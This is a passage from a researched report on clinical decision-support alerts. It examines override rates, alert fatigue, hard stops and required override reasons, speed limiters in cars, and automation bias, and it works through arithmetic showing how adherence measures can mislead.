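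The same arithmetic can show when an outcome has improved by more than adherence can explain. In San Diego, the share of patients who received the full sepsis bundle rose by 5.0 percentage points and the estimated death rate fell by 1.9 points. To explain the whole fall, the bundle would have had to save 38 of every 100 additional patients who received it, but only about 11 in 100 sepsis patients were forecast to die. The alert may have helped in ways that the bundle score does not measure, for instance by getting antibiotics to patients earlier within the permitted time. Boussina and colleagues also report that adherence rose at both hospitals while deaths fell significantly at only one, which makes it doubtful that adherence was the main cause.

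In the atrial fibrillation trials, prescribing rose only 6% with decision support, yet *Clinical decision support systems to optimize adherence to anticoagulant guidelines* found 82% fewer heart attacks and 89% fewer strokes and other clots. Such a small rise cannot plausibly explain such large reductions. Chance, or some peculiarity of the few trials that reported these events, is a more likely explanation.

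The lower death rate among patients who receive the full sepsis bundle, which hospitals often cite, can mislead because the bundle is easier to complete for some patients than for others. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* examined 590 patients under SEP-1, the version of the bundle on which American hospitals must report. Staff more often missed a step when the patient had no fever, was confused, had several other illnesses or was already in shock. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, completing the bundle was no longer associated with survival. A hospital therefore cannot infer lives saved from its adherence score, although the bundle may still be useful.

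Outcome measures can also be misleading, especially when they depend on what patients say or do. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Some patients presumably wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied when they got one. Software that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve care while increasing the share of patients who seek it elsewhere.

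Adherence and outcomes are most likely to improve together when the recommended action affects the measured outcome directly and quickly. In a 2024 kidney trial that Ismail and colleagues reviewed, doctors received prompts about treating high blood pressure. They took the recommended action for 49.9% of patients with the prompts and 34.6% without them. Systolic blood pressure fell by 14.6 mmHg with the prompts and 11.7 mmHg without them. The drugs lower blood pressure within weeks, and the researchers measured blood pressure itself.

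When a step's benefits are slower or rarer, one set of trials has to show that the step helps patients and another that the software makes it more common. Vaccination has both kinds of evidence, so even a 6-point gain is worth having across a large population. The fuller notes in Kenya and Nigeria do not yet have both. People who read the clinicians' plans judged them better, but nobody has shown that patients recover more often when clinicians write such plans.

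## Frequent alerts and why clinicians override them

Many of the prompts described so far remind clinicians of a missing step, whereas drug-safety alerts interrupt them when they are about to do something that may be dangerous. The most widely used kind warns of a drug interaction, in which one drug changes the effect of another. Clinicians dismiss most of these warnings, which could mean that they often break rules or that most of the warnings are not worth heeding.

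### How an interrupting alert works

When a clinician orders a drug, the software checks it and the patient's other medication against a list of drug pairs known to interact. If it finds a match, it opens a window over the ordering screen. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the window describes the interaction and the harm it could cause, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. The clinician has to respond before continuing, usually by cancelling one of the drugs or overriding the alert. A passive alert shows the information on the ordering screen and needs no response.

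In 2015 Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own record system with a commercial one, and Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) compared the two in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*. The old system warned doctors as soon as they selected a drug, made them respond to each drug pair separately, and interrupted them only for the more serious interactions. The new one, as the hospital set it up, interrupted for every level of severity and waited until the doctor signed the orders. By then the doctor had done most of the work of ordering, and might face several alerts at once and could dismiss them all with a single click.

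An alert can be correct about the drugs but irrelevant to the patient, and clinicians may override it for that reason. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most of the alerts from one customised system had appropriate content, but many were not relevant to the patient's situation. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) collected clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts. Some clinicians had overridden a pregnancy warning for a patient who could not become pregnant, or a duplicate-drug warning while they were moving a patient from one drug to another.

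A clinician who sees many such alerts learns that they are rarely useful. Dismissing an alert takes one click, which is faster than reading it, and usually nothing bad follows, so dismissing alerts becomes a habit. In a survey described in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. This habit is dangerous because serious alerts often look much like trivial ones, so clinicians may dismiss both.

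### Override rates and whether the overrides were right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto and colleagues, 2024), found an average of 90%. Rates differ so much between hospitals that neither average is much use for predicting the rate at a particular one.

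Clinicians who override an alert sometimes still intend to follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92.2%). Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of overrides, physicians said they would do what the alert advised, but the log recorded an override because the order went ahead.

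Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, point out that a physician who overrides an alert by promising to monitor the patient must still act after closing it. The override rate is the same whether the physician then orders the monitoring test, as the rule requires, or forgets to.

Judging whether an override was right requires reading the patient's record. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues reviewed the records for 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals. They judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger. The figure may not apply to other clinicians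 at these practices, because the researchers picked the 62 who overrode alerts most often and sampled eight overrides from each.

In other studies, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, according to O'Sullivan and colleagues. Reviewers within a study usually agreed well, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 in Poly and colleagues' review, far higher than in the Seoul study. The spread therefore probably comes from differences between the alerts and between the criteria. Reviewers who count a promise to monitor as a good reason will approve more overrides than reviewers who check whether the monitoring took place. The ratings do seem relevant to patient safety, since all five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked for drug injuries found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

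When clinicians override more alerts, a larger share of those overrides can be appropriate. Poly and colleagues list two studies of kidney-related alerts in intensive care, one from before the hospital changed its software and one from after. Clinicians overrode 74.4% of the alerts in the earlier study, and reviewers judged 27.0% of those overrides appropriate. In the later study, the figures were 97.1% and 87.5%. If the overrides that reviewers rated were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 54% of all kidney alerts under the old software and about 12% under the new. But clinicians may not have become more careful. The new software also warned about routine potassium and magnesium orders, and adding trivial alerts raises the share of appropriate overrides even if clinicians' judgment stays the same.

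### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Suppose doctors place 10,000 drug orders, of which 100 (1%) are dangerous. The software flags 90% of the dangerous orders (its sensitivity) and 10% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate), producing 90 true alerts and 990 false ones. The share of alerts that are true (the positive predictive value) is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%, even though the software classifies 90% of all orders correctly.

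With these alerts, an override rate of 92% could be perfect or disastrous.

| How doctors respond | Override rate | Share of overrides that are appropriate | Dangerous orders stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss only the false alerts | 92% | 100% | 90 |
| Heed one alert in 12, at random | 92% | 92% | 7 or 8 |
| Dismiss all the true alerts and heed 90 false ones | 92% | 91% | 0 |
| Dismiss everything unread | 100% | 92% | 0 |

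The share of appropriate overrides is not much more informative. Because 92% of the alerts are false, doctors who dismiss all of them unread are right 92% of the time. A hospital could therefore report that over 90% of its overrides were appropriate even if its alerts prevented nothing. A better measure is the share of true alerts that doctors heed. In Seoul, that share was under half, even though reviewers approved most of the doctors' responses.

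When dangerous orders are rare, reducing false alarms raises the positive predictive value far more than catching the last few dangerous orders does. In this example, increasing the sensitivity from 90% to 100% raises the positive predictive value only to 9%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises it to 48% and removes more than four-fifths of the alerts.

A stricter filter will usually miss some dangerous orders too. Suppose the sensitivity drops to 70%, so that the software gives 70 true alerts and 99 false ones. If doctors heeded half of the 90 true alerts before, they stopped 45 dangerous orders. To stop as many now, they have to heed 45 of the 70 true alerts, or about 64%. Whether they do depends on why they were dismissing true alerts before.

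### Overload and desensitisation

The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond properly less often because they get too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers use the term for two processes. Overload means the clinician has more information than they can sort in the time available. Desensitisation means an alert loses its effect through repetition, even on a clinician with time to read it. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts if the problem is overload, but changing how an old alert looks could also help if the problem is desensitisation.

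*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The researchers could not judge the relevance of so many alerts, so they counted how often a clinician received the same alert for the same patient within a year. These repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts.

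Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. These findings support the idea that overload comes from dividing attention among the alerts in a visit, and they give no evidence that a heavy workload alone makes clinicians accept fewer alerts.

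But clinicians can accept a smaller share of reminders and still act on about as many. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If that rises to 4.2 and the acceptance rate falls by 30%, the number accepted per visit falls by only about 8%, though the study's confidence interval is consistent with anything from a 21% fall to an 8% rise. Clinicians may have had time for roughly the same number of reminders per visit, however many appeared. In that case the extra reminders added no care, which is a good reason to remove them, but they did not clearly make clinicians worse at following the rules.

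The study also compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom fewer of the reminders were suitable. Overload does not explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, by a factor of 1.9 for each additional drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect that the patients differed, for example in how many medicines they took. The study could show little about the acceptance of drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

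The study found less support for desensitisation. The researchers followed six newly introduced reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, an influenza vaccine reminder for patients over 65. This was probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

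Six reminders are not many, and the clinicians already received more than 4,000 a year, so they could have become indifferent to reminders in general before the new ones arrived. Evidence on single alerts is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted a painkiller alert 60% to 66% of the time each year from 2020 to 2024. That alert depended on the patient's genes and appeared only 2,361 times, so clinicians had little chance to tire of it.

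Once clinicians in New York had overridden a reminder, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 87.9% of the time. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%. Some had probably stopped reading the alerts out of habit, but others may have had good reason to override them, because a warning that doesn't suit a patient the first time often won't suit that patient a few months later.

Ancker and colleagues also mention probability matching, people's tendency to respond to an alarm about as often as it proves real. If the doctors in the worked example did this and couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, they would heed about one alert in 12 and stop 7 or 8 of the 100 dangerous orders.

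Two later accounts describe this paper's results inaccurately. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, said the paper found no link between overrides and "repeated exposure to the same alert". That matches the test of new reminders but not the result for repeats, which was one of the clearest in the study. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) credits Ancker with evidence that more alerts make patients less safe, but the 2017 paper measured acceptance and had no data on safety.

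### Can anyone tell when clinicians have alert fatigue?

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to tell whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, so clinicians at a hospital with many useful alerts would count as fatigued. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

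The common claim that fatigue makes clinicians break rules therefore has weak support. The reasoning is often circular, since researchers treat a high override rate as a sign of fatigue and then give fatigue as the cause of the overrides. They would need to show that clinicians used to respond properly and that their responses got worse as irrelevant alerts piled up. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. They present the measure as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

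Comparing override rates across types of alert can help show whether clinicians dismiss alerts out of habit. Clinicians who dismiss everything out of habit should override serious and trivial alerts at similar rates. If they override one type more than the others, they are still telling alerts apart, and that type may have a fault of its own, such as a badly worded warning. In that case, cutting the total number of alerts might not help.

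*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that clinicians at one institution overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts about reactions that were not life-threatening and 98.5% of alerts about reactions that were. The similar rates could mean that clinicians override alerts out of habit. They could also mean that most alerts of both kinds were wrong, for instance because the patients had since taken the drug safely. Someone would have to check the overrides to tell these explanations apart.

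*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho et al., 2014) examined whether clinicians were right to override alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers with more than 20 such alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for those with fewer, which is consistent with alert fatigue. But reviewers judged only 29.4% of the sampled overrides appropriate, and the share was only slightly higher among prescribers who overrode less often. Prescribers received an average of about 115 alerts of all kinds in three years, or fewer than one a week. Some of those in the sample may have received many more, but volume is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some prescribers may not have known the dose limits, or may have disagreed with them.

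Clinicians' own reports of fatigue don't settle the matter either. In the interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some described less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on the alerts. Those clinicians could be the most fatigued by the measure Ray and colleagues propose.

Smart infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate and contain a library of safe dose limits, which staff can use or bypass. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) is unusual in measuring compliance with the library separately from overrides. It found that hospitals with more alerts had somewhat lower compliance (a correlation of −0.24), while override rates had no clear relation to compliance. Staff may bypass the library to escape its alerts, or a poorly maintained library may cause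 both the frequent alerts and the low compliance. If staff do bypass it, the override rate misses the most serious form of rule-breaking, because a pump without limits to check gives no alerts to override.

### Fewer and better-targeted alerts

Hospitals find it easier to add alerts than to remove them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses interviews to describe a hospital system that counts an alert as successful if it works as designed and gives accurate information, regardless of how often clinicians accept it or how it affects patients. Staff there knew they had too many interrupting alerts but changed or retired few of them.

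When a hospital removes alerts, the override rate can fall even if clinicians' behaviour doesn't change. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital switched off irrelevant alerts. This could happen if pharmacists had been accepting 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would still accept 7, but out of 50, so the override rate would be 86%.

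When the Boston hospital changed its software, drug-interaction alerts that interrupted clinicians rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and the acceptance rate for medium-severity alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. (The old system blocked the most severe combinations outright, so their acceptance rates are not comparable.) Wright, Aaron and colleagues found that acceptance fell even for identical pairs of drugs, so the new software's longer list of interactions cannot fully explain the drop.

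Even for the same drug pair, the acceptance rate can fall without doctors accepting fewer alerts. For amlodipine (a blood pressure drug) and simvastatin (a cholesterol drug), the rate fell from 20.6% to 5.8%, but the number of accepted alerts rose from 125 to 139 because the new system issued nearly four times as many alerts about the pair. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and the blood thinner warfarin, the number of alerts fell slightly and the number accepted fell from 133 to 61. The second pair is much better evidence that doctors had become less responsive.

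In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe alerts unless a doctor asked to see them. This halved the number of interaction alerts, but acceptance rose only slightly, from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the medium ones. Wright, Aaron and colleagues conclude that alert volume affects acceptance but that design probably matters more, especially whether serious alerts look and behave differently from minor ones. When the hospital first introduced such differences in its old system, acceptance of medium alerts rose from 10% to 29%.

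Doctors probably did not change more prescriptions after the cut in alerts. In the new system's first six months, they accepted 6.2% of all interaction alerts. After the cut, they saw about 50 alerts for every 100 they had seen before and accepted between 9% and 13% of them, or five or six. Doctors made about as many changes with half the interruptions, and more of the changes concerned serious interactions. This saved them time, but the researchers did not judge whether the responses were appropriate, so nobody knows whether adherence rose.

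Another hospital removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports no significant change in prescribing. The alerts evidently had little effect, so removing them was reasonable. But prescribing should have improved if the alerts had been distracting physicians from important warnings, and the study detected no improvement.

Machine learning can make alerts much rarer by looking for orders that are unusual for the patient. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested a system called MedGuard, which flagged 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and had 56.55% of its alerts accepted. Doctors could accept an alert by changing the prescription or by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which makes the record consistent but leaves the patient on the same drug. The study also had no control group.

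A similar system, MedAware, flagged 0.4% of prescriptions in a hospital ward, and doctors accepted 43% of its alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware gave close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older system and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The second figure more plausibly means changes per alert, in which case doctors made less than a tenth as many changes in total. Whether patients were better off depends on how many of the changes doctors no longer made would have been useful.

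More convincing studies measure what clinicians prescribe. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) tested an alert for patients with acute bacterial sinusitis. The software first ran silently, recording when it would have interrupted clinicians, and later showed them the alert. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, while supportive care, tracked as a comparison, barely changed. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. The 23-point gain in adherence is much larger than the average of 5.8 points that Kwan and colleagues found, though most patients still did not receive the best treatment.

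So an interruption can be worthwhile when it concerns a common error and recommends a specific action. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) notes that interrupting alerts are the only kind with support from randomised trials, which is a reason not to make every alert passive. The benefit to patients of drug interaction alerts is unproven. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing, but the odds of a harmful interaction were only 14% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

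*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* discusses the best test of targeting, a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units with 9,887 patients. The researchers limited the alerts to drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care, and switched the units to the new version in random order. Patients received 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the targeted alerts and 35.6 without them. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

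These results cover the drugs patients received and the monitoring staff carried out, so they are evidence of better adherence. They are weaker evidence that having fewer alerts helps, because only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial. In the other four, the targeted alerts were new, so part of the 12% may come from giving doctors a useful warning rather than from reducing the number of alerts.

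## Hard stops and required justifications

When clinicians dismiss most alerts, a hospital can show fewer alerts or make them harder to dismiss. Making alerts harder to dismiss changes what clinicians order, sometimes by a large margin, but it also hinders clinicians who have a good reason to go ahead.

### Degrees of force

The mildest tools are the passive notice and the alert that the operator can close with a click. An alert with a required justification lets the operator proceed only after choosing or typing a reason. A hard stop blocks the action entirely or until the operator takes another step, such as calling a pharmacist.

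Researchers define "hard stop" in different ways. Bresnick, in *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, quotes a team at Yale University that reserves the term for alerts that nobody can pass without a third party's permission. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies it to any alert that needs a response before the prescriber can continue, so an alert that only requires a reason would count. The paper also lists a gentler method, the pre-filled default, in which the order form already contains a permitted amount, such as three days of opioids.

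### A hard stop for a dangerous drug pair

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Brian Strom, who led two trials of stronger alerts at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Medicine that this was one of the "very, very few" drug interactions shown to matter. An alert about it is therefore not one of the trivial warnings that clinicians learn to ignore.

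Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, randomly assigned 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to a hard stop or to the usual practice. In the usual practice, a pharmacist telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs. The hard stop blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The clinician could then call the pharmacy or indicate in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Strom and Schinnar (2011) report in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* that clinicians used that exemption for only seven alerts.

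The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and in 20 of the 148 control-group cases (13.5%) that would have triggered the alert. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the hard stop were 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. Clinicians reordered in 42.8% of hard-stop cases and 86.5% of control cases, a reduction of about half, which is still a very large effect. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

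The university's ethics board had been so sure the hard stop would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. The board ended the planned seven-month trial after about six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive preventive treatment with it. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The researchers found no infection or blood clot caused by these delays.

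The alert clearly succeeded in deterring clinicians from ordering the two drugs together, with a gain of 44 percentage points, several times the average for decision support. But the desired-response rate counts every abandoned order as a good result, even if the patient needed the drug. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at the hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A rate of 100% would have meant that some of those patients went without treatment.

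The number of desired responses also overstates how many patients benefited. The 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so clinicians must often have triggered several alerts for the same patient. Four delays are a lot for 52 patients. Nobody compared how many patients bled in each group, and Strom and Schinnar conclude that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. Clinicians ordering the antibiotic saw instructions for urgent cases, but those ordering warfarin were told only to stop the antibiotic, with no guidance for patients who needed both drugs. They could still have got the order through by calling the pharmacist, but they had to know that. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

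### Requiring a reason

Strom's group also tested a milder alert at the same hospitals, for warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory drugs. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a passive commercial alert or a new one that required a response. According to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the new alert made prescribers pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it.

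The new alert made no detectable difference. Clinicians gave the desired response to 114 of 464 alerts (25%) when they had to answer and to 154 of 560 (28%) when they did not. The confidence interval allows for a true rate of about 15% to 35% with the new alert. This is compatible with the gain of about 5 points that Kwan and colleagues associated with required reasons, but not with an effect close to that of the hard stop.

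The two Philadelphia trials involved different drugs and control groups, and clinicians may have thought the anti-inflammatory combination less dangerous. Even so, the contrast suggests that compliance depends on how much trouble an override takes. Typing a few words takes seconds, but calling the pharmacy takes long enough that a clinician may reconsider or give up.

A required reason could still be useful as a record if clinicians gave real reasons, but at two Saudi hospitals they mostly did not. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them, "physician approved override" for 43.3%, and "physician reviewed drug interaction" for 7.8%. For nearly nine in ten overrides, the record shows at most that a physician knew about the alert. Staff typed their own text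 for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

Menus can produce more specific answers, though not always. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians chose "other" for 98 overrides and gave an explanation for only 18. Many of the specific answers are promises, such as the promises to monitor patients in the Medina study. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of 742 overrides, clinicians said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

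The same study also collected 98 free-text comments, which were much more informative. Some clinicians wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, others that they disagreed with the advice or that the decision belonged to another physician. Perhaps people write something useful when they have an objection, and type "Gjgfh" when they only want to dismiss the alert. A hospital could use the objections to find exceptions missing from its rule. It could also check the promises by looking in the patient's record for a new blood pressure reading.

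### Later reviews and workarounds

The Yale team reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, and most of the studies found that care improved. According to Bresnick, the improvements included fewer allergic drug reactions and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. Four studies compared hard stops with alerts that clinicians could override, and the hard stop worked better in three. In the fourth, both kinds of alert made staff renew orders for physical restraints more often, with no difference between them.

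None of the 32 articles compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, so the evidence that hard stops change behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that they are safe. A trial that counts only blocked actions will miss delays like those in Philadelphia, which Strom's group looked for every month. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, published 15 years after Strom's trial, still cites it as the warning about unintended consequences.

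Clinicians also find ways around hard stops. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, but doctors avoided the template, so documentation did not increase. Researchers in another study suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Many doctors who had to complete a pain assessment took the quickest route through it, even when that made the record inaccurate. False entries are worse than an ordinary override because an auditor who relies on the record will conclude that the rule was followed.

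Hospitals where clinicians accepted hard stops had usually involved them in designing the stops and responded quickly to complaints, or had rarely used hard stops. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) recommends including physicians and pharmacists in decisions about what to block.

### Speed limiters in cars

A speed limit is a more exact rule than any of these. A computer can compare a car's speed with the limit many times a second, and nobody has to judge whether the driver broke the rule. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues describe three forms of speed assistance in *Executive Summary of Project Results* (2008). An advisory system displays the limit and warns the driver, a voluntary system holds the car to the limit unless the driver overrides it, and a mandatory system has no override.

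Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, tested the voluntary form on 79 British drivers in Leeds and Leicestershire. Each drove a modified car for six months, with the system on only for the middle four. When it was on, the car ignored the accelerator if the driver tried to exceed the speed limit, and braked gently if necessary. Drivers could override the system by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor, and the system came back on once the car slowed below the limit.

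| Speed limit | Distance over the limit, before | With the system on | After | Distance with the system overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 13.3% |
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 16.3% |

Speeding fell while the system was on, though the changes on 20 and 60 mph roads could be due to chance. It returned to about its earlier level once the system was off, so neither the season nor the novelty of the car is likely to explain the fall. This return also suggests that the system restrained drivers without changing their habits, even though they reported a weaker intention to speed by the end.

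The speed limiter reduced speeding only from 39.5% to 35.0%, and overrides explain only a small part of what remained. On 30 mph roads, drivers had overridden the system for 8% of the distance, so most of the speeding took place with it engaged. The designers had allowed some tolerance so that cars could reach the limit uphill, which let them go slightly above it on flat roads. Serious speeding fell more clearly. On 70 mph roads, the speed that drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance dropped from 78.0 to 73.7 mph. Counting violations treats 31 mph and 45 mph in a 30 mph zone alike, so it understates the system's safety benefit.

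Young drivers, men, and people who had said they intended to speed overrode the system more than other drivers did. Lai and colleagues conclude that those who most need the system tend to use it least. Drivers also overrode it more often as they gained experience, much as the effect of the Philadelphia hard stop weakened after three months. The drivers were volunteers, and the researchers excluded people with serious driving convictions, so the worst offenders might override it even more.

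A mandatory system would solve that problem, but it could create another. Carsten and colleagues had 26 people drive in a simulator and meet slow cars on a rural road. When drivers couldn't override the system, they tried to overtake about half as often and completed 59% fewer manoeuvres. Fewer attempts are probably good for safety, but the attempts drivers did make were riskier. They spent about a second longer in the hatched area where the extra lane ended, and there were signs that they cut in more sharply. With the voluntary system, drivers overtook as often as with no system, because they routinely switched it off when overtaking.

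The researchers forecast that leaving the technology to the market would cut fatal crashes by 16% by 2070. If the government made it compulsory and removed the override, they forecast a cut of 42% from 2045. These figures come from models that link speed to crashes, so they probably leave out the riskier overtaking.

### When a block is worth its cost

A hard stop works by making overrides difficult, and equally so whether or not they are justified. Suppose clinicians place 100 orders that a rule forbids, and 10 of them are for patients who need the drug. With an ordinary alert, clinicians cancel 14 of the 90 unjustified orders and none of the justified ones. With a hard stop, they cancel 54 of the unjustified orders and 3 of the justified ones. If the rule is taken to include exceptions for patients who need the drug, adherence rises from 24% to 61%.

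Patients could still be worse off. If each bad order has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, the 40 extra cancellations prevent an average of 0.8 serious injuries. If each of the three patients left without treatment has a 30% chance of serious harm, the hard stop causes an average of 0.9. The adherence figures would not show this, because a delayed antibiotic and a prevented drug interaction each count as one case.

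Hard stops are easiest to justify when exceptions are rare or a mistaken block does little damage. One study in the Yale review found that a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money than an alert that doctors could override. A doctor who needs the second test loses some time phoning for approval, but a patient with a severe infection may not be able to wait for an antibiotic. Quick access to someone who can approve exceptions reduces the harm from mistaken blocks, provided the operator knows about it and the approver can tell a good reason from a bad one.

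Authorities can also reserve hard stops for the people who break the rule most. Auto Express (2026) reports that British road safety campaigners want a trial of limiters that stop repeat offenders from speeding, after police caught more than 270,000 drivers doing over 40 mph in 30 mph zones in 2025. This would restrain the drivers most likely to override a voluntary system, while everyone else could still accelerate out of danger.

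## Wrong, missing and withdrawn advice

Drivers break rules when they override a speed limiter, as do doctors when they dismiss a valid alert, but operators can also break rules by relying on a machine that is wrong. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, produces commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

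Suppose a hospital's rule is to halve the dose of a drug for patients with failing kidneys. If the software recommends the full dose and the doctor prescribes it without looking at the kidney test, that is a commission error. If the software normally warns about such patients but doesn't this time, and the doctor assumes from the missing warning that the full dose is safe, that is an omission error. In both cases, the doctor knew the rule and could have checked the test.

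Doctors also make mistakes without software, so a wrong decision made with it is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. To identify the bias, researchers have to compare decisions on the same cases with and without the software.

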